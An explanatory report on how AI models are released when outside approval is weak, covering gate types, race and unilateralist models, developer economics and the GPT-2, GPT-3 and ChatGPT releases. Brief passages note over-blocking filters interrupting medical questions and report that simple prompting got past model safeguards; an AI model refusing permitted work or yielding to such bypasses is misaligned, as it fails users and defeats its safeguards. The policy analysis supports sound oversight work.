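# How AI models are released when approval before release is weak or absent

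## What is a pre-release approval gate, and what makes one weak?

A pre-release gate is any check that an artificial intelligence (AI) model must pass, or that people expect it to pass, before its developer lets outsiders use it. Some gates are only a few days of testing by the developer's own staff. The strictest is approval, or licensing, which makes release unlawful until an authority consents. New drugs and aircraft need such approval before they reach the American market, but AI models mostly do not. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a law that requires developers to get official consent before a release, and the companies behind the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have largely decided for themselves what to release, to whom and when.

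*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable models, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, without a regulator's explicit consent. That consent must rest on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. The definition therefore requires a legal bar, an outside decision-maker, explicit consent, and evidence. Most arrangements for AI have one or two of these, so people can easily disagree about whether a government "approves" AI models because they have different parts in mind.

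### How a model reaches people

A developer first trains a model by running a huge amount of text and other data through a program and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program performs well. A general-purpose model about as capable as the best in existence is called a frontier model. The finished weights amount to a single computer file, and according to *Certified Safe*, anyone who obtains that file is in much the same position as if they had trained the model themselves, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars.

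Next, the developer's own staff usually start using the model, for instance to write code or run research. This is internal deployment, and outsiders may not know it is happening. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that until recently governments learned of a new frontier model only when its developer announced it or chose to tell them. The developer can switch off an internal model at any time.

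Outsiders then get access, often in stages. A limited preview opens the model to a chosen list of users, such as security researchers or a few business customers. General availability opens it to anyone who registers or pays. Widening access in planned steps is called staged release. Throughout, the model stays on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures, recommends starting with a small group because the developer can then update or shut down every copy with little disruption if something goes wrong. Withdrawing the model is still technically simple after general availability, but it is more disruptive because other firms have built products on it by then, and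 the developer cannot withdraw what users have already made with it.

Publishing a model's weights is the irreversible step in a release. Once the weights are on the internet, anyone can copy them, run the model on their own machines and strip out its safeguards. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) separates models with downloadable weights from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Both are popularly called "open-source", and developers cannot recall either kind once the weights are published.

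Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts release options into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. Developers need not move through these levels in order, and many stop before the last. More open releases give up control over the model, while more closed ones concentrate power in the company that keeps it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that developers choose these release levels for their own products. An approval gate in the stronger sense requires someone other than the developer to have a say in the release.

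### Six features of a gate

Six facts are enough to describe an approval gate: who decides, whether the law requires the check, what triggers it, when it happens, what standard applies, and what happens after a refusal.

The people who test a model may not be the ones who decide whether it is released. In 2026 the US government blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the government's own testing centre had only a peripheral part in those decisions, and rivalry among people close to the president settled the Anthropic case. A check is also weaker when the law does not require it, because a developer that ignores a request may face no consequences beyond displeasure, whereas ignoring a legal requirement risks a penalty.

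An approval gate needs a trigger that an authority can observe early. The usual candidate is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). Belfield concedes in *Certified Safe* (2024) that it would be more direct to act on dangerous capabilities, but developers often discover those only after training, or even after release. Compute is therefore a rough proxy. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, and when the paper appeared, no existing model had crossed the line that triggered the US reporting rule of the day. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues define frontier models by the severe dangers they could pose. They admit that this is too imprecise for a legal text and suggest compute as a starting point for regulators to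 refine, since better data and algorithms can also produce a leading model.

The later a regulator refuses approval, the less the refusal can prevent. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the regulator would authorise the training run itself, partly because thieves can steal a finished model before its release. A check just before release is simpler and lets examiners work with the complete model, but by then the developer has already paid for training and there is a model to steal.

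The standard for approval is probably the least settled feature of a gate. A drug regulator judges whether a medicine is safe and effective, using trial methods developed over decades. The British government's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed, described the testing of AI models as a new science with virtually no established standards of best practice, and declined to designate any system "safe". Even an authority with full legal power over releases would have to decide on that basis.

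A regulator can withhold approval without rejecting a model outright. Belfield imagines one that could send a developer back to run more tests, add safeguards or train the model further. A gate is weaker if a missed deadline counts as approval, because products can then get through when staff are busy. *Certified Safe* recounts that the American drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject a new drug, and any drug not rejected by then could go on sale.

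### Types of gate

The types below range from no check to a legal veto, followed by removal after release. Governments may rely on removal where they have no pre-release gate, though it is not strictly one itself.

| Type | Who decides | Is it law? | Trigger and timing | Standard | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | The developer, by default | No | None | None | Nobody is in a position to refuse |
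| Developer's own gate | The company's leaders | No | A capability level that the company chose; before release, sometimes before internal deployment | The company's own policy | The company delays, adds safeguards or changes the policy |
| Voluntary testing agreement | The developer; a government body only tests | No | The developer offers a model, usually before release | The testers' judgement | The developer may release anyway |
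| De facto licensing | Officials in practice, the developer on paper | No | Official concern about a particular model; before release | Often unwritten | Release is lawful but costly |
| Filing or notification | The developer, unless the authority may object | Yes | A class of product; before or shortly after release | Complete papers, sometimes test results | No launch if the authority has a power to refuse; otherwise the launch goes ahead |
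| Approval (licensing) | The authority | Yes | A class of product or a compute threshold; before release, sometimes before training | Evidence that meets written requirements | Release is unlawful |
| Removal after release | An authority or court | Yes | Harm or new evidence; after release | A legal ground such as public safety | The developer withdraws the model; copies of open weights remain |

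The developer's own gate is normally based on a safety framework, a written policy on which safeguards each capability requires before the company proceeds. The public learns the outcome mainly from the system card, a report on capabilities, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model.

The rows are not ranked by force. Filing is a legal duty, but if the government has no power to refuse, it may hold back fewer models than de facto licensing, where developers wait for a government's consent because refusing to wait would hurt them. China's filing system for public chatbots shows how close a registration duty can come to an approval requirement. The American arrangement is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to submit their strongest models, or "covered frontier models", for review. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for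 AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing what such models can do in a cyberattack.

Voluntary testing depends on government bodies with technical staff, most importantly CAISI and UK AISI. CAISI, a centre inside the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models by agreement with their developers but cannot approve, block or recall them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, is a research organisation that tests leading models before and after launch but cannot forbid a launch.

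CAISI has changed its name twice, but its duties have changed less. The government set it up as the AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order, according to NIST (2024). It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists guidelines, voluntary agreements, evaluations and work abroad against "burdensome" foreign regulation among its duties, but no power to approve releases. Under the agreements, developers frequently hand over versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can see the model's underlying capabilities (NIST, 2026). By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, and all five major American developers were taking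 part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

### Four ways to be weak

A gate can be weak in four ways, and one gate can suffer from several of them.

- An absent gate is one that nobody has built. In 2024, by the account in *Certified Safe*, any firm in the United States could legally train a model of any size at any level of risk.
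- A voluntary gate binds only those who agree to it, for as long as they agree. Leading companies bring their models to CAISI before release "on a voluntary basis", in the words of NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.
- A temporary gate closes and then opens again without leaving a lasting rule behind. The Commerce Department blocked Mythos and Fable through export controls in 2026, and access to them later reopened.
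- An unenforced gate has terms that no one checks. Leading AI companies signed a safety pact with President Trump in September 2026, and in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that his administration had not said how it would monitor whether they keep to it.

The September pact is both voluntary and unenforced, which is common. These weaknesses need different fixes. Congress could make a voluntary check legally required by passing a statute, but without inspectors it would still be unenforced.

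Weak gates can still reveal problems. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI, even though the companies were not required to give it access. A strong gate doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour government intervention and discuss licensing as one option, warn of both overregulation and regulators who move too slowly for the technology.

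### One model, three gates

Suppose a company, Northfield, has trained a model named Larch that writes excellent code. In internal tests with its safeguards off, Larch also breaks into computer systems about as well as a competent professional. Northfield has added a filter that blocks hacking requests, and it wants to make Larch generally available in a month.

If the only gate is Northfield's own, its safety framework might require a filter that withstands a set amount of expert attack. If the safety team finds that the filter falls short, the chief executive or the board can stop Larch before or after launch, since it runs on the company's servers. They can also decide that the shortfall is tolerable, describe it in the system card and go ahead, or rewrite the framework. They would be tempted to release Larch anyway if a rival had launched a similar model the week before, and no outsider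 has standing to object.

Suppose Northfield also signs a voluntary testing agreement and sends Larch to UK AISI three weeks before launch. The testers find a way round the filter within hours and send the company a written report. (The AI Safety Institute reported in 2024 that simple prompting immediately got past the safeguards of the models it tried, and that more elaborate methods took a couple of hours.) Northfield may well fix the flaw, if only because the testers know about it. The report gives a better reason to stop the release, but only Northfield can stop it. That changes if officials have other leverage over Northfield, such as government contracts or export controls, and let the company know that they would prefer a delay. The agreement has then begun to turn into de facto licensing, and the reason for stopping Larch is whatever worries the officials, whether or not it is written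 down.

Under an approval rule, Northfield must apply to a regulator. The compute used to train Larch might trigger this requirement, and under a scheme like the one in *Certified Safe*, the regulator would have had its first chance to refuse before training began. Before launch, the regulator checks the evidence against written requirements, including one on resistance to misuse for hacking. It can demand a better filter and new tests, or refuse outright, and Northfield breaks the law if it launches anyway. But the regulator needs defensible grounds to refuse, and "withstands expert attack" is hard to define when someone eventually gets past every filter. If the rule also treats silence past a deadline as approval, as the 1938 law did, an understaffed office could let Larch through by failing to respond in time. And if the rule covers only public release, Northfield can keep using Larch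 internally after a refusal, as its engineers may already have been doing for months.

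## Why do developers release early, and governments hold back, when approval is optional?

If no outside body can stop a release, the developer picks the date by weighing what the company would lose from a delay against what it would gain. The company bears almost all of the losses, but most of the benefits of waiting go to people outside it, who have no say in the date.

### One developer's choice

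Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has finished a model and can release it now or spend another month on tests and safeguards. The extra month would cost the company $100m in revenue, but cut the chance of a $50bn harm, such as a wave of cyberattacks on hospitals, by one percentage point. That would save society $500m on average, five times what the developer gives up.

The developer makes a different comparison, because it pays for only part of the harm. If lawsuits and lost business would leave it with 10% of the damage, waiting saves it $50m and costs it $100m, so it releases. The break-even share is 20%, where the saving equals the lost revenue. In general, waiting pays for the developer only if

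share of the harm it bears × reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm > cost of waiting.

Few developers have reason to expect to bear even 20% of the harm from their models. To win damages, victims of a cyberattack would have to show which model the attackers used, and probably that the attack would have failed without it. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so a start-up with $5bn in assets bears at most a tenth of a $50bn harm, whatever a court orders. That limit matters less for the richest developers. Anthropic held about $132bn in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June 2026, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026).

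The same calculation can also favour release. If the extra month cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save society $50m, and a rule forcing the developer to wait would probably cost more than it saved. Counting the developer's lost revenue as a loss to society is a rough approximation, since some of that money would go to rivals or arrive later. In practice nobody knows the reduction in risk to within a factor of ten, and the people best placed to estimate it work for the company that wants to launch.

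### Rivals raise the price of waiting

When competitors are close behind, the cost of a delay is no longer a fixed $100m but depends on what they do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of such a race. The paper is about the extreme case of a race to build the first very powerful AI, but the model fits any technology in which the first to finish gains a large advantage.

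In the model, n teams compete. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's system works, and 0 if the winning system causes a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team can win by skimping on safety.

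Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by moving alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

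s = μ/(en),

or at total safety if μ is at least en. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions.

How much risk teams take depends on what they know about each other's capability. If each of n teams knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), where e is enmity and s is capped at 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up: s = Δ/e, with the same cap. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses s = 0.3, because if it were more cautious, the runner-up would be tempted to drop its own precautions and overtake.

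The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The risk of disaster always rises with enmity between teams and always falls as skill matters more (a higher μ). It is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

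This pressure is separate from the problem in the release-or-wait calculation, where the developer rushed because it paid for only a tenth of the harm. In the race model, the winner cuts corners even though a disaster would wipe out its whole payoff. Making developers pay for all the damage they cause would therefore help, but it would not end the race.

A contributor to *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The simplest version is a minimum safety level that binds every team. With five teams, full enmity, μ = 2, no information and no regulator, each team chooses s = 0.4, wins one time in five and averages a payoff of 0.08. If a rule forces all five to s = 1, each still wins one time in five, but its average payoff rises to 0.2. All five are better off under the rule, but each would gain by breaking it alone, so a developer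 can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still launch on schedule.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits this pattern, though it doesn't prove the motive. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* points out that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the release of new capabilities, and that the company then launched Claude Opus 5.5 after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the company's prospectus to mean that it will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

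The model's reliability depends mostly on its assumption of a single race with a single winner. Real developers race again every few months and several of them sell at once, so losing one round is less serious than in the model. Repetition could also help them cooperate, since a company that breaks an understanding faces the same rivals in the next round. But Armstrong and colleagues describe a process in which each team cuts its precautions a little further in response to the others, and repeated releases give teams many chances to do this.

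The model also treats safety purely as a disadvantage. The objection in the LessWrong discussion is that a system needs some safety to work at all in the real world. This seems right for reliability, because nobody will pay for a coding assistant that deletes their files. The objection is weaker for precautions against misuse, since the customer who pays for an AI system is not the person a hacker uses it to attack. Nobody has measured e or μ for a real company, so the model can show the direction of each factor's effect but can't forecast the risk. If any of its cases resembles the present industry, it is probably the one where everyone's capability is known, since developers publish test scores with each launch, and in that case a small lead leaves little room for caution.

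### The unilateralist's curse

If developers cared only about the public good, the race would stop but some harmful releases would still happen. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, someone takes the step more often than is good.

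Suppose five developers have models with the same dangerous capability, and releasing any of them would be a mistake. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that at least one releases is therefore 41%, and it rises to 65% with ten developers, because the most optimistic developer in effect decides for the rest.

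Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner has bid more than everyone else thought the item was worth and has quite possibly paid too much. By the same logic, a developer about to release something that four capable rivals have held back should ask what they noticed, because it may have misjudged the risk. Anthropic, for example, concedes in its prospectus that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will get them right (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

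Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* proposes group decisions, deliberation with others before acting, and a norm of deferring to the rest of the group as remedies. A majority vote among the five developers would release the dangerous model less than 1% of the time, since at least three of them would have to err. Requiring all five to agree would be safer still, but if each developer also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, this rule would block 41% of safe models. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without general consent, relying partly on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. That objection is strongest where society can undo a mistake, so it applies less to open weights than to a chatbot that the developer can switch off.

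All these figures assume that the developers err independently, but they probably don't. They use similar tests, hire from the same pool of researchers and often send models to the same government testers. If they always made the same errors, the chance of a mistaken release would drop from 41% to 10%. If half of each developer's 10% came from a flaw in a test that all five share and the other half from independent slips, the chance that at least one releases by mistake would be 27.5%.

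When errors are shared, a majority vote lets the dangerous model through about 5% of the time instead of less than 1%, because the flawed test misleads everyone at once. A regulator that relied on the same test would make the same mistake. An outside check is therefore most useful when the checkers use their own methods.

The first release also gives other developers less reason to wait. Once one developer has released a dangerous capability, a month's delay by a second developer prevents less harm, but the second developer loses at least as much by waiting as it would have before.

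### What a month is worth

Leads at the top of the market are short. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the median time that a model stays the best at about seven weeks in 2026. If rivals keep to their own launch dates, a one-month delay uses up more than half of that time. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, gives a longer half-life of six to twelve months for leads on standard tests. The note adds that customers who have built a model into their software stay after the lead has gone. A newcomer therefore has reason to release quickly and win those customers before they settle, while an established company can more easily bear a month's delay.

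The best financial evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires for selling shares to the public, which the company published on 26 October. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* quotes the central figure, that model versions less than six months old brought in over 80% of revenue in the three months to 30 September. Azhar's *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (2026) concludes that new models seem to be the key to growth.

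The 80% figure measures how quickly existing customers switch to a new version, not how much money a delay would lose, since many of them would have gone on paying for the old one. Still, revenue is large enough that losing a small share of it matters. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $16.96bn, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, or roughly $5.7bn a month. The $100m in the invented example is less than 2% of a month's revenue.

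A better test is how a company does when its models fall behind for a while. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and by about 47% in the third. thezvi blames the slowdown mainly on Anthropic's models being worse than OpenAI's for a time. He also mentions claims that demand is weaker in summer, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that demand for its products may be nearing saturation. One quarter at one company isn't enough to separate these explanations, but it does suggest that developers' managers would have good reason to fear being second.

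Fixed costs add to that fear. By 30 September Anthropic had committed to spend about $895bn, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express. Understanding AI calculates that the company's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup such commitments. Prices are also falling. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after a fivefold cut by OpenAI in July, and that freely downloadable models trail paid ones by only about four months. A model released late therefore sells for less, while the computing bills stay the same.

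Anthropic also tells investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. This is the trade-off in the race model, but it is weaker evidence than the revenue figures because companies that sell shares list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

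A company can hold a model back from customers and still use it to speed up its own research. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic told investors it uses each version of Claude to build the next. This makes a delayed release less of a setback, but the risks of internal use remain.

### What slows developers down

Developers sometimes hold models back, and several announced delays in 2026. Some of the reasons are commercial. Liability is the most direct of these, because it increases the share of the harm that the developer bears. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns investors that people could sue it over damage its models cause. The warning doesn't show how large that share would be. If a developer would have to bear 20% of the damage for waiting to be worthwhile, it will not wait when it expects courts to assign it only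 5%.

Reputation also gives developers some reason to be careful, but its effects are shared with rivals. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's standing and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did not cause it. If rivals share the blame for one company's accident, that company bears less of it, and a careful developer gets only part of the credit for its care.

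A shortage of computing capacity can force a company to launch a model slowly, whatever it thinks about safety. Answering users' requests takes expensive chips that the company also uses to train its next model. Anthropic told investors that without enough computing capacity it might be unable to serve its customers adequately, according to Financial Express. A limited preview lets a company sell scarce capacity to a few customers first. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company restricted a launch because it was worried about misuse or because it was short of chips.

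Staff can object, and they are hard to replace. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that the world was in peril. His colleague Jacob Coxon left in September. According to the website The State of AI, safety resignations have become so familiar that the industry tends to dismiss them. Employees who own shares gain from fast sales, so staff pressure does not always favour delay.

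Large customers can also push a developer towards either caution or speed. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can cut their spending at any time, Muppidi and Hirsch report. A bank or hospital chain that fears a security breach may want a longer trial. But it may also leave for a better model, or complain that the safeguards interfere with ordinary work. In early September Anthropic promised that a new release would bring 85% fewer interruptions to medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). More accurate filters could explain part of such a drop without any loss of safety. Either way, the old filters blocked questions from paying customers to protect people who mostly did not pay Anthropic.

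Calling a model dangerous also has publicity value. A company that says its model is too powerful for general release tells customers and investors that it has a very powerful model. Anthropic's founders wrote to prospective shareholders that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which is both a warning and an advertisement. Coxon expected to be suspected of seeking publicity, and wrote that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt". A warning is more believable when the company gives something up, or when outside testers have confirmed the danger. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed delaying the training of a powerful new model over security concerns. That makes its warnings somewhat more believable, because a delay in training delays every product that follows.

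### Why governments hold back

Most governments have left the choice to developers, even though a government ought to be more cautious than a developer. The victims of a cyberattack are a government's citizens, so it bears far more than 10% of the harm and would choose to wait in the release-or-wait calculation.

Officials most often cite rivalry with other states as their reason for holding back. *AI race*, an EA Forum reference page, raises the concern that a race between governments could do more damage than one between firms, because it could also destabilise relations between great powers. In the race model, states have high enmity, and a domestic approval requirement slows only the firms within a government's reach. Officials conclude that a country that regulates first will lose.

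The model only partly supports the argument that "if we slow down, they will win." Two teams with full enmity (μ = 1) and no information normally face a 50% chance of disaster. If one team commits itself to total safety and the other knows it, the second team can win without cutting as many corners, so its best safety level is s = 0.82. The risk of disaster falls to about 12%. The cautious team wins a third of the time instead of half, but its average payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because its wins never end in disaster. With four rivals instead of one, however, the cautious team almost never wins, and the others race much as before. The argument is therefore weaker between two teams than in a crowded field, provided that the rival believes the commitment, and governments rarely make their commitments easy to believe.

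Governments also depend on the companies they would regulate. The American and British testing bodies see unreleased models because developers agree to show them, so an agency that publishes harsh findings or asks its government to block a launch could lose access to the next model. Expertise is scarce in government because few civil services can match the salaries that AI companies can afford. Anthropic, for example, earned more than $6.6m in revenue per employee in the year to September 2026, according to thezvi. Without their own experts, officials have little basis for questioning a developer's assurance that its model is safe.

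Economic interests also make it harder for governments to refuse a release. Developers have committed to spending on data centres and power supplies, which regions compete to host. Much of the stock market's value now depends on the expectation that AI will be profitable. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI falls short: falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay, and promised revenue that never arrives. A minister who delayed a leading model would visibly put all of this at risk, and nobody would see the harm that the delay prevented.

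Governments also hold back partly to avoid blame. When the law requires approval, an official signs off on each release and answers for it if something goes wrong, whereas the developer takes the blame if approval is optional. A government that requires approval also has to base its decisions on a science of testing that its own experts call immature. Leaving things alone is therefore safer for officials, as long as nothing dramatic happens.

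After a scare, the same officials face blame for doing nothing, and they may act within days. Because they have no approval law, they use powers that legislators wrote for other purposes, as the Commerce Department did when it applied export controls to Mythos and Fable.

The prospect of such interventions also affects when developers release. Suppose the invented company for which waiting costs $100m has a release worth $1bn over its lifetime. It expects a 20% chance that a scare at another firm will lead the government to freeze new launches next month, without affecting models already on sale. That risk adds $200m to the expected cost of waiting. The break-even share of the harm rises from 20% to 60%, so the company has a stronger reason to launch at once. If officials instead act only against the company whose model caused the scare, each company stands to lose more from its own accidents,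 which gives it a reason to wait.

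## How did developers release models when the decision was theirs alone, 2019 to 2025?

From 2019 to 2025, American developers chose when to release a model and in what form, with little reason to fear that officials would block a launch. The releases of OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT and Meta's Llama set patterns that others followed. Newer models have since overtaken all four, and the US government now intervenes in some launches, but companies still use the release methods they worked out then.

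### GPT-2 (2019): one model in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam and abuse. The company therefore published only a small version and held back the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

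OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights in February 2019, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company wanted to use what it learned from each version to decide about the next. OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger versions, and one, at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355 million version scored 6.07, the 774 million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model.

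Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction from language researchers to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Some of them thought that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned the fanfare. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, replied in the same article that the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was setting one.

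By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Etzioni's institute and the University of Washington held back the large versions of a similar model called Grover, and a student in Munich dropped his plan to publish a copy of GPT-2 after talking to researchers. But students at Brown University did publish a copy, partly to prove that they could build it.

When the staged release ended, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had watched public forums and found some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical skill, but no sign that anyone was writing code for it. Solaiman and colleagues concede that this monitoring would miss skilled criminals and states, and mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Another research partner, a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute, showed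 that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. The monitoring can't show whether the staged release prevented harm or the fears were exaggerated from the start, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

### GPT-3 (2020): a service with a waiting list

OpenAI launched GPT-3 through an API in June 2020 and never published its weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the income would pay for its research, most small firms could not afford to run so large a model, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. OpenAI had learned from GPT-2 that misuse is hard to prevent once people can download a model.

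OpenAI at first limited access to approved users and reviewed each customer's application before it went live. Reviewers considered how risky the application was, who would use it and how freely those users could generate text. This review worked much like licensing, though OpenAI's own products did not need a license at the time.

The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described the API's first phase as a free two-month private trial, but the waiting list lasted 17 months. VentureBeat reported that, despite the waiting list, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 by March 2021, in more than 300 applications that together produced 4.5 billion words a day.

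OpenAI ended the waiting list in November 2021 and credited better safeguards, including a free content filter and versions of the model that followed instructions more closely (OpenAI, 2021). It also had commercial reasons. In August, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, had opened a model of similar size to anyone who signed up, and in June, EleutherAI, a volunteer group, had published the weights of a much smaller one. OpenAI did not mention either release, so their influence on the date is a guess.

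The best evidence for this method is what OpenAI learned by running the service. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes it had not expected. It had prepared for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and users who role-played racist fantasies. It had capped the length of the model's answers to hinder long misleading articles, but a trial showed that the cap made little difference to how often users broke the rules. A company that had given away the weights could not have run that trial or acted on the result. However, the count covers only the people OpenAI caught, and the company had an interest in showing that the method it sold was safer.

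Developers still offer their strongest paid models in this way. The list of approved customers has also returned, in the limited previews of 2026.

### ChatGPT (2022): two weeks from order to launch

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, free and with no waiting list, and called it a research preview. The underlying model had finished training early that year. OpenAI (2022) admitted that ChatGPT sometimes gave convincing but wrong answers and followed harmful instructions, and said it wanted users' feedback to find problems it did not know about. The need to study risks had been one of OpenAI's reasons for delaying GPT-2, but it was now a reason to release ChatGPT.

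The timing had more to do with a competitor. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in early 2022 and held it back to do safety research. Daily Sabah, drawing on Reuters interviews, reports that rumours of the project reached OpenAI in mid-November, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, ordered staff to produce a chatbot as fast as possible. They released it in two weeks. OpenAI had considered launching an assistant with its next model, GPT-4, in March 2023, so the rumour may have brought the launch forward by three or four months. The account relies on unnamed people, but it fits the race models, in which a developer has more to lose by being cautious when a rival is close.

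Few people at OpenAI expected much from the launch of ChatGPT. Willison (2023) quotes a press account in which many employees, some of them in safety roles, did not realise that it had happened. Staff who did know bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million in five days. OpenAI was already selling similar models to developers, so the technology was not a big step. The launch mattered because it gave the general public access to the model. OpenAI had also badly underestimated how many people would use it, and that kind of error makes it hard to plan safeguards.

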